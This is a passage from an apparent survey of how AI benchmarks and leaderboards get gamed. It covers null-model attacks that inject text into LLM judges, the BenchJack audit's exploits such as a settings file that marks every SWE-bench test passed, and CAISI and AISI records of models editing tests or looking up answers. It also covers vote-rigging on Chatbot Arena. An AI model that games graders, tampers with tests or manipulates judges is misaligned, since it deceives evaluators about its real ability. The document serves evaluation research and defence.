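LivingArena's ranking changed little when Chen and colleagues repeated the tournament under other rules. Assigning the domains instead of letting the question writers choose them gave a rank correlation of 0.976 with the usual version, and giving less strategic advice gave 0.964. Correlations with other tests were much lower, at 0.406 for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and 0.314 for MMLU-Pro, which had scores for only six of the models. Two unrelated rankings of ten models often have a correlation of 0.3 in either direction, so neither figure is clearly different from zero.

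Chen and colleagues also ran the same ten models through an older contest, *Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), in which one model writes a question, two others debate it, and a committee of models picks the winner. The Auto-Arena and LivingArena rankings were almost uncorrelated (−0.018). Claude Opus 4.7 came first in Auto-Arena and seventh in LivingArena.

Chen and colleagues attribute the differences to what each test rewards. That is plausible, but it leaves buyers unsure which ranking to trust. A contest that agrees with established tests on one group of models may also not do so on another. In 2024, Auto-Arena's ranking of 15 models had a correlation of 0.92 with Chatbot Arena, but for the ten newer models, the published ranks give only 0.32. SKATE, which tests only the prediction of code output, had correlations of about 0.9 with MMLU-Pro on only six models and with GPQA,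 a set of graduate-level science questions, on only five.

### Ask-E: scoring the question by who can solve it

SKATE rates models only on their answers, and LivingArena's Elo rating combines answering questions with writing them. *Ask-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026) scores only the writing. A model has to write a maths question that exactly one of two other models, the solvers, answers correctly. It first gives both solvers four trial questions and reads short summaries of their solutions.

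In one session, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote questions for a small model, Ministral 3B, and a larger one, Qwen3.5-27B. Both solved a problem about remainders and one about a sequence. Then Ministral failed to count the eight-letter strings of A, B and C that don't contain "AB". Gemini's final question was a variation that asked how many six-letter strings of A, B, C and D don't contain "AB". Qwen gave the right answer, 2,911, and Ministral answered 2,397.

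The author doesn't supply an answer key, so Gemini 3.1 Pro solves each final question three times, and the question counts only if the three answers agree. Each of the five authors wrote for all 190 pairs of the 20 solvers, ten times per pair. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the best author, with a success rate of 44.9%. Its double role doesn't seem to have biased the results, because using Claude Opus 5 as the grader changed no author's rate by more than 0.6 percentage points. Without the trial questions, Gemini's rate fell to 16.3%, mostly because its questions were too easy. Knowing something about the opponents can therefore help an author a lot, though it hardly affected SKATE's rankings.

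Luck can also produce a success, since each solver answers the final question only once. If each has an even chance of solving it, exactly one will be right half the time, which is higher than Gemini's 44.9%. The rule about three matching answers excludes questions with no stable answer, such as the result of a coin toss, but it allows a question that Gemini solves reliably and each solver gets right only half the time. Luck was probably not the main source of success, because in most pairs the same solver won almost every time.

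When only one solver was right, it was usually the stronger one. The weaker solver succeeded where the stronger one failed in only 75 of Gemini's 1,900 sessions. A developer who wanted to make a better rival look bad would need questions like these, and collecting 100 of them at that rate would take about 2,500 sessions. Targeting such questions might take fewer sessions, but the developer would also have to repeat each question to remove lucky results.

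Developers can also train a model for this task. When Pratt and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, its success rate rose in all three runs. Its average accuracy on four maths tests changed much less, by between −0.7 and +3.1 percentage points. A similarly trained model might rise in the rankings of a contest like LivingArena while improving only slightly at solving problems. Whether this would count as gaming depends on whether the contest claims to measure question writing or general ability.

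### How a contestant could game the contest

None of these experiments included a developer who was trying to cheat. The table lists what the researchers observed, what remains untested, and the rule that limits each method.

| Method | What is known | Rule that limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing self-favouring questions | Observed in SKATE after filtering; nobody has tested deliberate filtering | In LivingArena, authors don't answer their own questions |
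| Reusing one successful trick | LivingArena's authors returned to domains where they had scored a hit | SKATE rejects near-duplicates; LivingArena discounts repeated hits |
| Submitting a wrong answer key that graders accept | Untested as a strategy | SKATE runs the code; Ask-E takes no key from the author; LivingArena requires three acceptances |
| Hiding weak spots | LivingArena tells every model to do this; nobody has measured the effect | The author learns whether each answer was right |
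| Going easy on a model from the same company | Untested | No specific rule in SKATE or LivingArena |

Submitting a wrong answer key may be the most effective method in LivingArena. If the panel accepts a wrong key, an opponent that gives the right answer loses the point. The average question in the tournament had a 10% chance of a hit, so for winning games, a wrong key is better than an average honest question if the panel accepts it more than 10% of the time. If the three judges make independent mistakes, each would have to overlook about 46% of wrong keys to reach that rate, since 0.46³ is about 0.10. If they all make the same mistakes, each would have to overlook only 10%, so adding judges helps only if their errors differ.

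Chen and colleagues have not yet had experts or tools check the accepted questions systematically, but their published results give a rough limit on accidental errors. GPT-5.5's answers agreed with the key on 98.6% of the valid questions it received, so at most 1.4% of those keys were wrong, unless GPT-5.5 made the same mistakes as the models that wrote the questions. At that rate, about 42 of the 3,010 accepted questions would have wrong keys, compared with 358 hits in total. The estimate doesn't cover GPT-5.5's own questions, which produced 83 of the hits, or show what would happen if a model deliberately chose errors that would fool the panel.

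Hiding weak spots seems less useful. LivingArena instructs the answering model not to reveal the limits of its knowledge and to appear confident even when it guesses. This can hide a lucky guess but not a wrong answer, because the question's author receives the grade. A model could instead fail on purpose in a strong domain to draw the next questions there, but at the observed rates it would lose more than it gained. A hit raises the chance that the next question stays in the domain by about 16 percentage points, so the model would take one certain hit to prevent at most 0.16 of a hit on the next question. In SKATE's main game, question authors didn't receive their rivals' scores, so models had no reason to hide weak spots.

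Leniency between one company's models could affect the ranking more. Turning one loss into a win adds 32 Elo points, which is the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google had two other models in the tournament, and each played four games against Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could have lost on purpose by asking easy questions and giving wrong answers, though this would help only in games that Gemini 3.1 Pro would not otherwise have won.

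To do this without outside help, a model would have to recognise its relative, since LivingArena's instructions don't name the opponent. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) tested ten models on a related task. Each wrote questions designed to identify itself, then tried to pick its own answer from several. The models showed no consistent ability to do so. But these models are old, and a developer could train its entries to exchange a signal, such as an unusual phrase.

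Chen and colleagues ran a larger tournament with 18 models from seven companies, and removed each company's models in turn. The order of the remaining models hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.991. But this check can't detect leniency between models from the same company, because it removes the models that would have benefited along with those that helped them.

A better check would compare how often models miss questions written by models from their own company and by models from other companies. Even a clear difference would not prove leniency, because models from one company probably know many of the same things, so a question that its author can answer may be easy for the company's other models too. *Play Favorites* (2025) describes the same problem with models used as judges, where a judge may give its own answers higher marks because they are better. A tournament organiser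 could avoid the problem by leaving games between models from the same company out of the ratings. Auto-Arena already has a similar rule, which excludes judges from its committee if they are from the same family as either contestant.

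## Answers and programs that earn marks without doing the task

In LivingArena, a question writer could gain a point from a wrong answer key if the panel of judges missed the mistake. A search can also target the grader more directly by looking for an answer or a file that earns full marks on any question, even if the model under test has no ability to do the task.

People use the word "cheating" for three different things here:

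- A researcher proves that a score can be faked, and publishes the method as a warning.
- A developer submits a faked score to a leaderboard.
- A model takes a shortcut during a test, although nobody told it to.

A researcher who proves that a program can earn marks on a benchmark without doing the task has revealed a weakness in the benchmark, but the proof doesn't make any published score false. If a model takes such a shortcut during testing, its score can be false even if its developer acted honestly.

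### One fixed answer to every question

Some benchmarks consist of open-ended requests with no answer key, so a language model acts as the judge. They are a quick and cheap substitute for human votes like those in Chatbot Arena. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 requests. For each one, the judge receives an answer from the model being tested and an answer from a fixed reference model, and gives a probability that each is the better one. If pᵢ is its probability for the tested model's answer to request i, then

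win rate = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₈₀₅) / 805

Judges tend to favour long answers, so the leaderboard also reports a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. Arena-Hard-Auto makes similar comparisons on 500 requests. MT-Bench has 80 questions, and its judge gives each answer a mark from 1 to 10.

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, entered a "null model", a few lines of code that return the same text to every request, in all three benchmarks. The judge was a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. Texts that contained only self-praise won less than 1% of the time on AlpacaEval, but a text that imitated the layout of the judge's form did far better. The judge failed to recognize where the submitted answer ended, and evaluated a fake comparison inside it instead of the real one.

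The team then searched for a string of tokens to add to this text. The search minimised

L = −Σ log p

where p is the judge's probability for the null model on one practice request, and the sum covers several requests, with the null model's answer placed first and second. The program made random changes to the string and kept those that lowered L. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.9 on one request, that request's term falls from 0.69 to 0.11. The search needed the judge's probabilities, which the provider's interface supplied, but not its weights. For AlpacaEval it ran for 384 steps on ten requests.

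| Entry | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard-Auto | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best verified real model, October 2024 | 57.5% | 51.3% | 82.6% | 8.96 |
| Fixed text, written by hand | 76.8% | 59.5% | 67.2% | 7.75 |
| Fixed text with searched string | 86.5% | 76.9% | 83.0% | 9.55 |

The null model's lead on Arena-Hard-Auto is well within the margin of error. On AlpacaEval, the length control raised the null model's score because its answer was short.

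The ten practice requests came from a public dataset, not from the benchmarks. The fixed text works on unseen questions because it is unrelated to any of them and exploits the judge and its form, which stay the same throughout the test. Keeping the questions secret gives little protection. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as judge, the null model's length-controlled win rate was 95.4% when the search used only public requests and 99.8% when it used the test's own.

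That judge had almost completely resisted the hand-written text, which won only 2.9% of the time. Zheng and colleagues suggest that weaker models are harder to fool in this way because they follow instructions less well. But a longer search, of 8,192 steps, overcame its resistance. A benchmark organiser who finds that a few known tricks fail on a judge therefore still knows little about what a search could do.

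The team tried two defences:

- **Hiding the form.** They searched using only reworded versions of the judge's form, then tested the result on the original. It still reached 92.1% with Llama 3 8B as judge.
- **Filtering strange text.** Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. They set a limit just high enough to pass all the reference model's answers, and the hand-written text passed too.

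A human reader would spot a null model at once, so a developer who wanted to cheat would more plausibly add such text to real answers. Zheng and colleagues found that this also worked. When they added the text to GPT-3.5's answers and used Llama 3 models as judges, the win rate rose above 90%.

### Judges since 2024

No one seems to have published a repeat of the null-model experiment on the judges of 2026, but related work suggests that judges newer than GPT-4 share the weakness. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested ten nearly empty answers on judges that decide whether an answer is correct. GPT-4o accepted an answer consisting only of punctuation, such as a colon, up to 35% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o1 were also vulnerable. Judges trained to resist such answers accepted almost none of the ten, though a new search might find others that they wrongly accept.

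*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) compared attacks and defences more broadly and found that a judge's robustness depends heavily on the model and the wording of its instructions. A survey of the results, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), reports that the instructions alone could shift robustness by up to 40 percentage points. Ordinary attacks failed against PAI-Judge, a commercial service from Alibaba with its own defences, but combining a text found by automated search with a long irrelevant ending raised the average mark it gave from about 1.5 to over 6.

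### The Berkeley audit

Benchmarks for AI agents (language models that can run commands and use other tools) often use a program to grade the agent's work. In SWE-bench Verified, a well-known example, each of the 500 items is a real bug report from an open-source project. The agent submits a change to the code, and the grading program runs the project's tests on it.

The tests run in the same environment as the submitted change. The grader first restores certain test files, in case the agent has altered them, but leaves new files in place. The testing software automatically loads one kind of settings file, so an agent can earn full marks without fixing the bug by adding a nine-line file of that kind that changes every test result to "passed".

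In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley announced that an automated agent had found ways to fake scores on eight such benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports scores of about 100% on six of them, 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests the use of a desktop computer. In May, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) described an audit of ten benchmarks using a program called BenchJack. It obtained near-perfect scores on nine of them, this time including OSWorld. On the tenth, AgentBench, it succeeded mainly on the database tasks.

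BenchJack directs a coding agent (Claude Code in these experiments) through three stages. The agent maps how a benchmark runs and marks its tasks, searches the code for eight kinds of flaw, and then writes and improves an exploit. BenchJack reported 219 flaws in total.

| Kind of flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent and grader share an environment | An added file changes the test results in SWE-bench Verified |
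| Answers are within the agent's reach | Part of NetArena has its 5,000 questions and answers in a public code repository |
| Grader runs the agent's text as code | AgentBench does this with some answers to database tasks |
| Answer can give orders to a judge model | WebArena puts the agent's answer into the judge's prompt without marking it off |
| Text matching is too loose | One long list of common answers satisfies many WebArena items |
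| Scoring logic has gaps | MLE-bench doesn't count a run as failed if the scoring program crashes |
| Grader trusts a result the agent could have written | FrontierSWE reads the score from a folder that the agent can edit |
| Agent has needless permissions | AgentBench's database tasks run with control over the host machine's containers |

Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Flaws that affect every task matter far more, because one is enough for a perfect score. Six of the ten benchmarks could be gamed mainly because the agent shared the grader's environment or could write the results that the grader relied on.

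### What the audit counts as proof

Wang and colleagues required each exploit to run through the benchmark's official procedure and get a high score from the benchmark's own grader, so suspicious code alone did not count. The exploit also had to use a default or minimal agent and only the information and actions available to a model during the test, and the benchmark could not be altered beforehand.

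One of the WebArena exploits seems to break this last rule. It replaced both the agent's model and the judge model with a stand-in program. A developer running the benchmark could make that substitution, but a model taking the test normally could not.

BenchJack also had the benchmark's source code and was explicitly told to look for flaws. Because it searched with full knowledge of the grader, its near-perfect scores are weak evidence of how often a model under test would find the same exploits.

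### Patches and the maintainers' response

The maintainers of these benchmarks do not appear to have responded publicly to the audit, and the only reported fixes for its exploits come from the audit team's own trials. A second coding agent patched each benchmark, after which the original exploits almost always failed. But when BenchJack searched again, only four of the patches had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, which tests work on the command line, remained easy to exploit. In Rainbow Teaming, training Llama 2 likewise protected it much better against the old prompts than against a new search.

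Three rounds of patching and searching reduced the share to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, and to below 10% on AgentBench and SWE-bench Pro. Wang and colleagues call the first two "unhackable", though zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploit. Benchmarks that ran the agent and the grader in one process were much harder to repair, because the repair requires separating the two rather than correcting a line of code.

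Some benchmarks have changed for other reasons. *Benchmarks as Software* describes repairs to 28 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, released as version 2.1. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists the causes as outdated dependencies, budgets too small for valid solutions, and instructions that did not match the tests. BenchJack exploited a different flaw. The repairs raised scores by up to 12 percentage points but barely changed the ranking of 19 agents. Version 4.0 dropped two tasks because their solutions were public, according to Terminal-Bench's release notes.

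OpenAI had stopped using SWE-bench Verified before the audit, after finding faulty tests in 59.4% of the problems it checked. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, it recommended SWE-bench Pro for the time being, but BenchJack then obtained a near-perfect score on that benchmark too.

### Models that take shortcuts unasked

The best-documented account of models cheating on their own comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman described how CAISI used a language model to search its old test records for successful cheating and had people confirm each case. They distinguish solution contamination, where a model finds information that reveals the answer, from grader gaming, where it satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended task.

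| Benchmark | What the models did | Share of records, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Looked up the hidden string or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a later version of the code, which contained the fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code just to satisfy the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Crashed a server without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

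These figures are lower bounds, since the search may have missed cases, and they are averages over several models. All five cases in the third row came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which gained about one percentage point on 498 tasks, enough to pass a close competitor.

Failed attempts were much more common. CAISI found that every model tried at least once to guess a hidden string on Cybench, and none succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, several models edited the tests, but the grader restored the files. OpenAI's o3 also added a settings file to try to make the tests load a newer version of the code. That failed too, though the Berkeley exploit later succeeded with a similar file.

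CAISI defines cheating by what the evaluator meant to measure, not by what the model intended or what the rules forbade. CAISI's *Background* explains that an unintended solution spoils the measurement either way, and puts models that keep to the spirit of the task at a disadvantage. "Cheating" is therefore a harsh word for some cases. For example, CAISI had not told models that they couldn't look up Cybench walkthroughs.

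Other evaluators have found much higher rates. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the scoring in more than 30% of runs, according to Wang and colleagues. Buntz reports that the rate reached 100% on some tasks where the model could see the scoring function. The rate therefore depends greatly on the task and on what the model can see. The most direct test uses tasks that can only be passed by cheating. CAISI cites such an experiment by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, in which some leading models cheated in most cases and more capable models generally cheated more.

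Newer models still take shortcuts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran several models 475 times each on hacking tasks. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of attempted cheating of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. The differences among the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. AISI counts actions outside a task's scope or against its rules, a narrower definition than CAISI's. These attempts may not have raised any published scores, because AISI reviews its records by hand and knows of no successful cheating in the results it reports.

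Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, describes an agent that tried to reproduce a bug from 2019. The agent found that the installed program already worked, inferred that somebody had fixed the bug, and searched for the fix. Another agent found a web page with the hidden tests and the official solution.

In response to its findings, CAISI decided to run coding tests fully offline and to limit internet access in hacking tests to software installation and approved sites. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* also advises evaluators to state exactly the rules they mean to enforce and to publish their test records. CAISI had run SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and discovered the difference only by reading the other evaluators' records.

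A developer's advertised score can also include answers obtained by a shortcut. IQuest-Coder-V1 reportedly scored 81.4% on SWE-bench, but Wang and colleagues say it got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the project's history. It might have fixed some of those bugs without copying, so the score was not necessarily inflated by a quarter.

### Developers who submitted inflated scores

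Some developers have themselves also supplied the answers or changed the test conditions. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* names three products whose entries broke the leaderboard's rules.

OpenBlock first ran its program OB-1 on Terminal-Bench with altered time limits, and said it hadn't known this was forbidden. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) records that OpenBlock resubmitted OB-1 with the correct limits and returned to first place. A later version of OB-1 contained encrypted solutions. Terminal-Bench removed it, and OpenBlock apologised publicly.

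QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, uploaded the folder of tests for each task. The company said its software setup had caused this by accident. Terminal-Bench removed the entry but invited the company to resubmit.

The third case, ForgeCode, is harder to classify. It led the leaderboard on 30 March 2026 with 81.8%. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues searched 364 records of its runs and found that a notes file had given the model the exact answers to two tasks. They call this cheating by the developer. Terminal-Bench says that the agent itself downloaded solutions and put them in the file, and it scored those trials as zero instead of removing the entry. The published records contain only parts of the files, so they don't show who wrote the answers.

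Stein and colleagues estimate that without the notes file ForgeCode would have scored 71.7% and ranked 14th. To get this figure, they replaced every result in which the file was mentioned with the result of another agent using the same model. The two tasks with clear evidence account for at most 2.2 points of the 10.1-point drop, since each of the 89 tasks is worth about 1.1 points. The rest of the drop depends on the assumption that the file gave an unfair advantage in the other cases too.

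### Has anyone used a published exploit to fake a score?

No developer is publicly known to have submitted a null model's text, or used one of the Berkeley exploits, to raise a leaderboard score. The developers in the Terminal-Bench cases used cruder methods, such as giving the agent the answers. OB-1 also predates the audit. Monk Z (2026), in *How to Achieve #1 on Terminal Bench*, examined OB-1's program on 13 March, when it was in first place. Monk Z develops a rival agent and so had a reason to look.

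Influence in the other direction, from earlier incidents to the research, is better documented. Models had found ways around the tests before Wang and colleagues automated the search. The researchers based their eight kinds of flaw on earlier incidents, and built the SWE-bench exploit by hand after reading about IQuest-Coder-V1.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has done it. A null model is easy to recognise, but a short instruction to the judge inside an otherwise normal answer might go unnoticed, especially if the developer runs the test privately and publishes only the score. Terminal-Bench now requires a full record of every passing run and has a language model check these records for shortcuts. Harbor offers 1,000 labelled records for testing such checkers, of which 469 are examples of cheating by the developer's software and 373 of shortcuts by the model. (Its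 makers selected these records, so the proportions don't show how common cheating is.)

An entrant can also attack a language model that reads its records to judge them. Stein and colleagues used their own detector to find groups of harmful requests. Adding text found by automated search to the requests cut the detector's average precision, which measures how well it ranks the harmful ones first, from 0.10 to 0.01.

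## Chatbot Arena: choosing the best of many entries and steering the votes

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, has no answer key or grading program to attack. A visitor writes a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for one of them or declares a tie before the site reveals their names. Visitors write new prompts every day, so a developer can't simply memorise the test. But a developer can enter many versions of a model and publish only the best, and anyone can try to work out which model is answering and vote for or against it.

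According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a method related to Elo that fits all the votes at once. As in Elo, a language model rated 20 points above its opponent should win about 53% of their battles. The company that runs the site sells evaluations, including to developers whose models it ranks.

### Meta's Llama 4 entry

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, the announcement, which Willison's *llama 4* reproduces, gave a Chatbot Arena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Llama 4 Maverick. The downloadable version was a different model. After complaints, Chatbot Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. Its answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle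 with*. When Chatbot Arena tested the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd. Meta said it had tuned the experimental version for conversation, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the site's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". However, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (interview summarised in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher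 like me what to do*).

The rating of 1417 reflected visitors' real preference for the entry's answers, but it was misleading because readers took it for the rating of the model they could download.

### The best of 27 entries

Meta had also tested many other versions. The site lets developers enter unreleased models under code names, see their ratings privately, and withdraw the models. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected battles from January to March 2025 and found 27 private entries from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for questions about images. According to the paper's conference abstract, the developer with 27 entries then published one model, which ranked second. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

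Entering 27 versions and publishing the best is a search with a budget of 27. It raises the published rating even if all the versions are equally good, because each measured rating is the true rating plus a random error, and the developer picks the entry with the luckiest error. Against evenly matched opponents, the standard error after n votes is about 347/√n points, which is 10 points after 1,200 votes. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected gain depends only on the standard error and the number of entries:

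| Equally good entries | Expected error of the best, in standard errors | In points, if the standard error is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

Meta's actual gain from luck is unknown, because the ratings of its private entries are not public and the versions were probably not equally good. If the versions' true ratings also vary, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the measured ratings have a standard deviation of about 14. The highest-rated of 27 versions will then score about 28 points above the average version. Half of that lead is luck and disappears with new votes, while the other half remains because visitors like this version better.

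Singh and colleagues tested both situations on the site. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling the operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The standard errors were about 11 points, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so visitors probably preferred the higher-scoring version.

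### The operators' reply

The operators disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, published when the site was called LMArena. They objected that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so the test gives no evidence that the copies perform differently. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who could publish the higher score of two equally good copies would still gain from chance.

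LMArena's criticism of the estimated size of the effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues also simulated the strategy. A summary in their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 entries, but the main text reports about 50 points from 20 entries. These can't both describe the same simulation, since more entries should give a larger gain. By the arithmetic above, the first result needs a standard deviation of about 65 points between the entries' measured ratings, and the second about 27. LMArena says that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily, and puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The simple formula gives a similar figure for that case, 14 points.

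The operators add that the bias shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive, and that helping developers find their best model is good. But a rating brings a developer most of its publicity at launch, before many new votes have come in. The site had first replied that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. Willison objected that this ignores the main point, which is that the developer can choose what to release after seeing all the scores.

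The operators say private testing is fair because every developer may test as many versions as the site has capacity for. They also say they had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as they had for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues had already answered part of this, saying that they entered private versions only for their experiments, after learning from the operators that other developers did so.

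### Unequal shares of the battles

Each battle also gives the developers of the two models a prompt from a real user. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. An OpenAI or Google model took part in as many as 34% of a day's battles, while the maximum for a model from the small company Reka was 3.3%. Private entries also increase a developer's share of the prompts. Cohere's rose from 5.9% with one entry to 19.4% with three.

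LMArena counters that open models had 40.9% of the battles, not the 8.8% it attributes to the paper. The figures differ mostly because they use different definitions of "open". The 8.8% covers only fully open models, whose developers publish more than the weights. Adding models with downloadable weights brings the paper's total to 38.6%.

Prompts from one month help a developer prepare for the next, because visitors submit some of the same prompts again. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Arena battles. They tested the copies against Llama 3.1 8B on the 500 prompts in Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge.

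| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on Arena-Hard more than doubled, while accuracy on MMLU fell slightly. The operators object that Arena-Hard is judged by a language model instead of human votes, so the experiment doesn't show that a model's rating on the site would rise as much. The objection is fair, especially since the null model fooled another judge on the same requests. Still, a large gain on Arena-Hard with no gain on MMLU suggests that the training taught the model to answer Arena's kind of request rather than making it more capable in general.

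The site also retires older models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though only 47 were officially listed as retired. Retirement matters because visitors' prompts change. English fell from over 80% of prompts in 2023 to nearly 50% by January 2025, and a model that is good at Russian would have gained from this change only if it was still appearing in battles.

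### The rules in 2026

Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated on 30 April 2026, still lets developers test several unreleased versions, see the results privately and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had recommended that the site publish the score of every version tested and limit how many can be tested at a time, for example to three, but Arena has done neither.

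LMArena has instead applied a warning label to more models. In 2025, it planned to mark a score as provisional only if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. Since September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, any model tested anonymously before release has a "preliminary" score until enough new votes arrive. How well this works depends on whether the old votes still count. Suppose a developer picks a version whose rating is 20 points too high after 1,200 votes, and 2,000 new votes follow. The rating is still about 7.5 points too high if the site pools all the votes, but the bias is gone if it uses only the new ones.

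Other rules address the Llama 4 case and the complaints about data. A developer that wants a public score shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the entry if they differ. Arena now publishes a list of retired models and gives more weight to kinds of battles that are rare in the data, so that frequent appearances alone should not affect a rating. It still shows new and leading models more often and shares conversations with developers that test unreleased models. An older version of the policy, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, capped the release of votes at 20%, but Singh and colleagues note that a developer that serves the model through its own interface receives every prompt anyway.

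### Finding out which model is answering

All these methods work with honest votes, but a voter who can identify the models can also vote dishonestly, for a chosen model or against its rivals. The simplest way to identify a model is to ask it. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) found that asking "Who are you?" identified the developer or model family more than 90% of the time for each of the seven models it reported. However, Chatbot Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model gives its name.

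Huang and colleagues therefore trained detectors that recognise a model by its choice of words. For each prompt, they collected 50 answers from the target model and 50 from a mixture of 21 others, counted how often each word appeared, and fitted a simple classifier to the counts. The classifier was right 92–96% of the time on ordinary English prompts. With the best type of prompt for each model, often maths, code or a language other than English, accuracy exceeded 95%. Even using just the length of an answer gave an accuracy of around 70%.

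These tests were easier than real voting because half the answers came from the target model. On a site with 129 equally common models, a given model appears in only 1.6% of battles. If a detector catches 95% of the target's answers and wrongly flags 5% of other models' answers, then in 1,000 battles it will find the target about 15 times and raise nearly 100 false alarms. The mistaken votes would be spread over many models, so they might not hinder the attacker much, but they could make the attacker easier to spot.

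### How many votes it takes

Huang and colleagues estimated how much effort an attack would take by adding fake votes to 1.7 million real ones. The attacker voted only when the detector reported the target model. Every prompt the attacker sent counted as an interaction, whether or not a vote followed.

| Target model | Change in rank | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
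| GPT-4o mini | 4th to 5th | 163 | 10,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Llama 13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Votes make up about 1.5% of the interactions throughout, which is how often the target would appear. The vote counts therefore seem to leave out false alarms, and the interactions are a better measure of the work involved.

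An attacker can use the other 98% of battles too. Suppose the target is tenth, just behind model X. A vote for any other model against X lowers X's rating, so the target can pass X without taking part in the battle. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, wrote a program that identifies both models in a battle. It calculates the ratings that would result from a vote for either model, a tie, or an abstention, and picks the option that most helps the target against the model one place ahead. A second version needs only the public ratings, not the past votes.

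With 20,000 votes and perfect knowledge of the models' names, these two methods moved a target up about ten places on average, compared with four for voting only in the target's own battles. They still moved it up five or six places when it never appeared. Min and colleagues then ran a more realistic simulation with 25 models and a classifier that identified the right one 79% of the time. The average gain was about five places with the past votes and three without them. The four targets in that simulation started between 11th and 21st, so it is weak evidence about the top of a leaderboard, where models tend to have more votes and are harder to move.

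### Defences, and who could get round them

Without any defences, Huang and colleagues put the cost of an attack at $440, almost all of it for training the detector. Their formula for the total is

cost = (number of accounts × cost per account) + (N × cost per action) + cost of the detector

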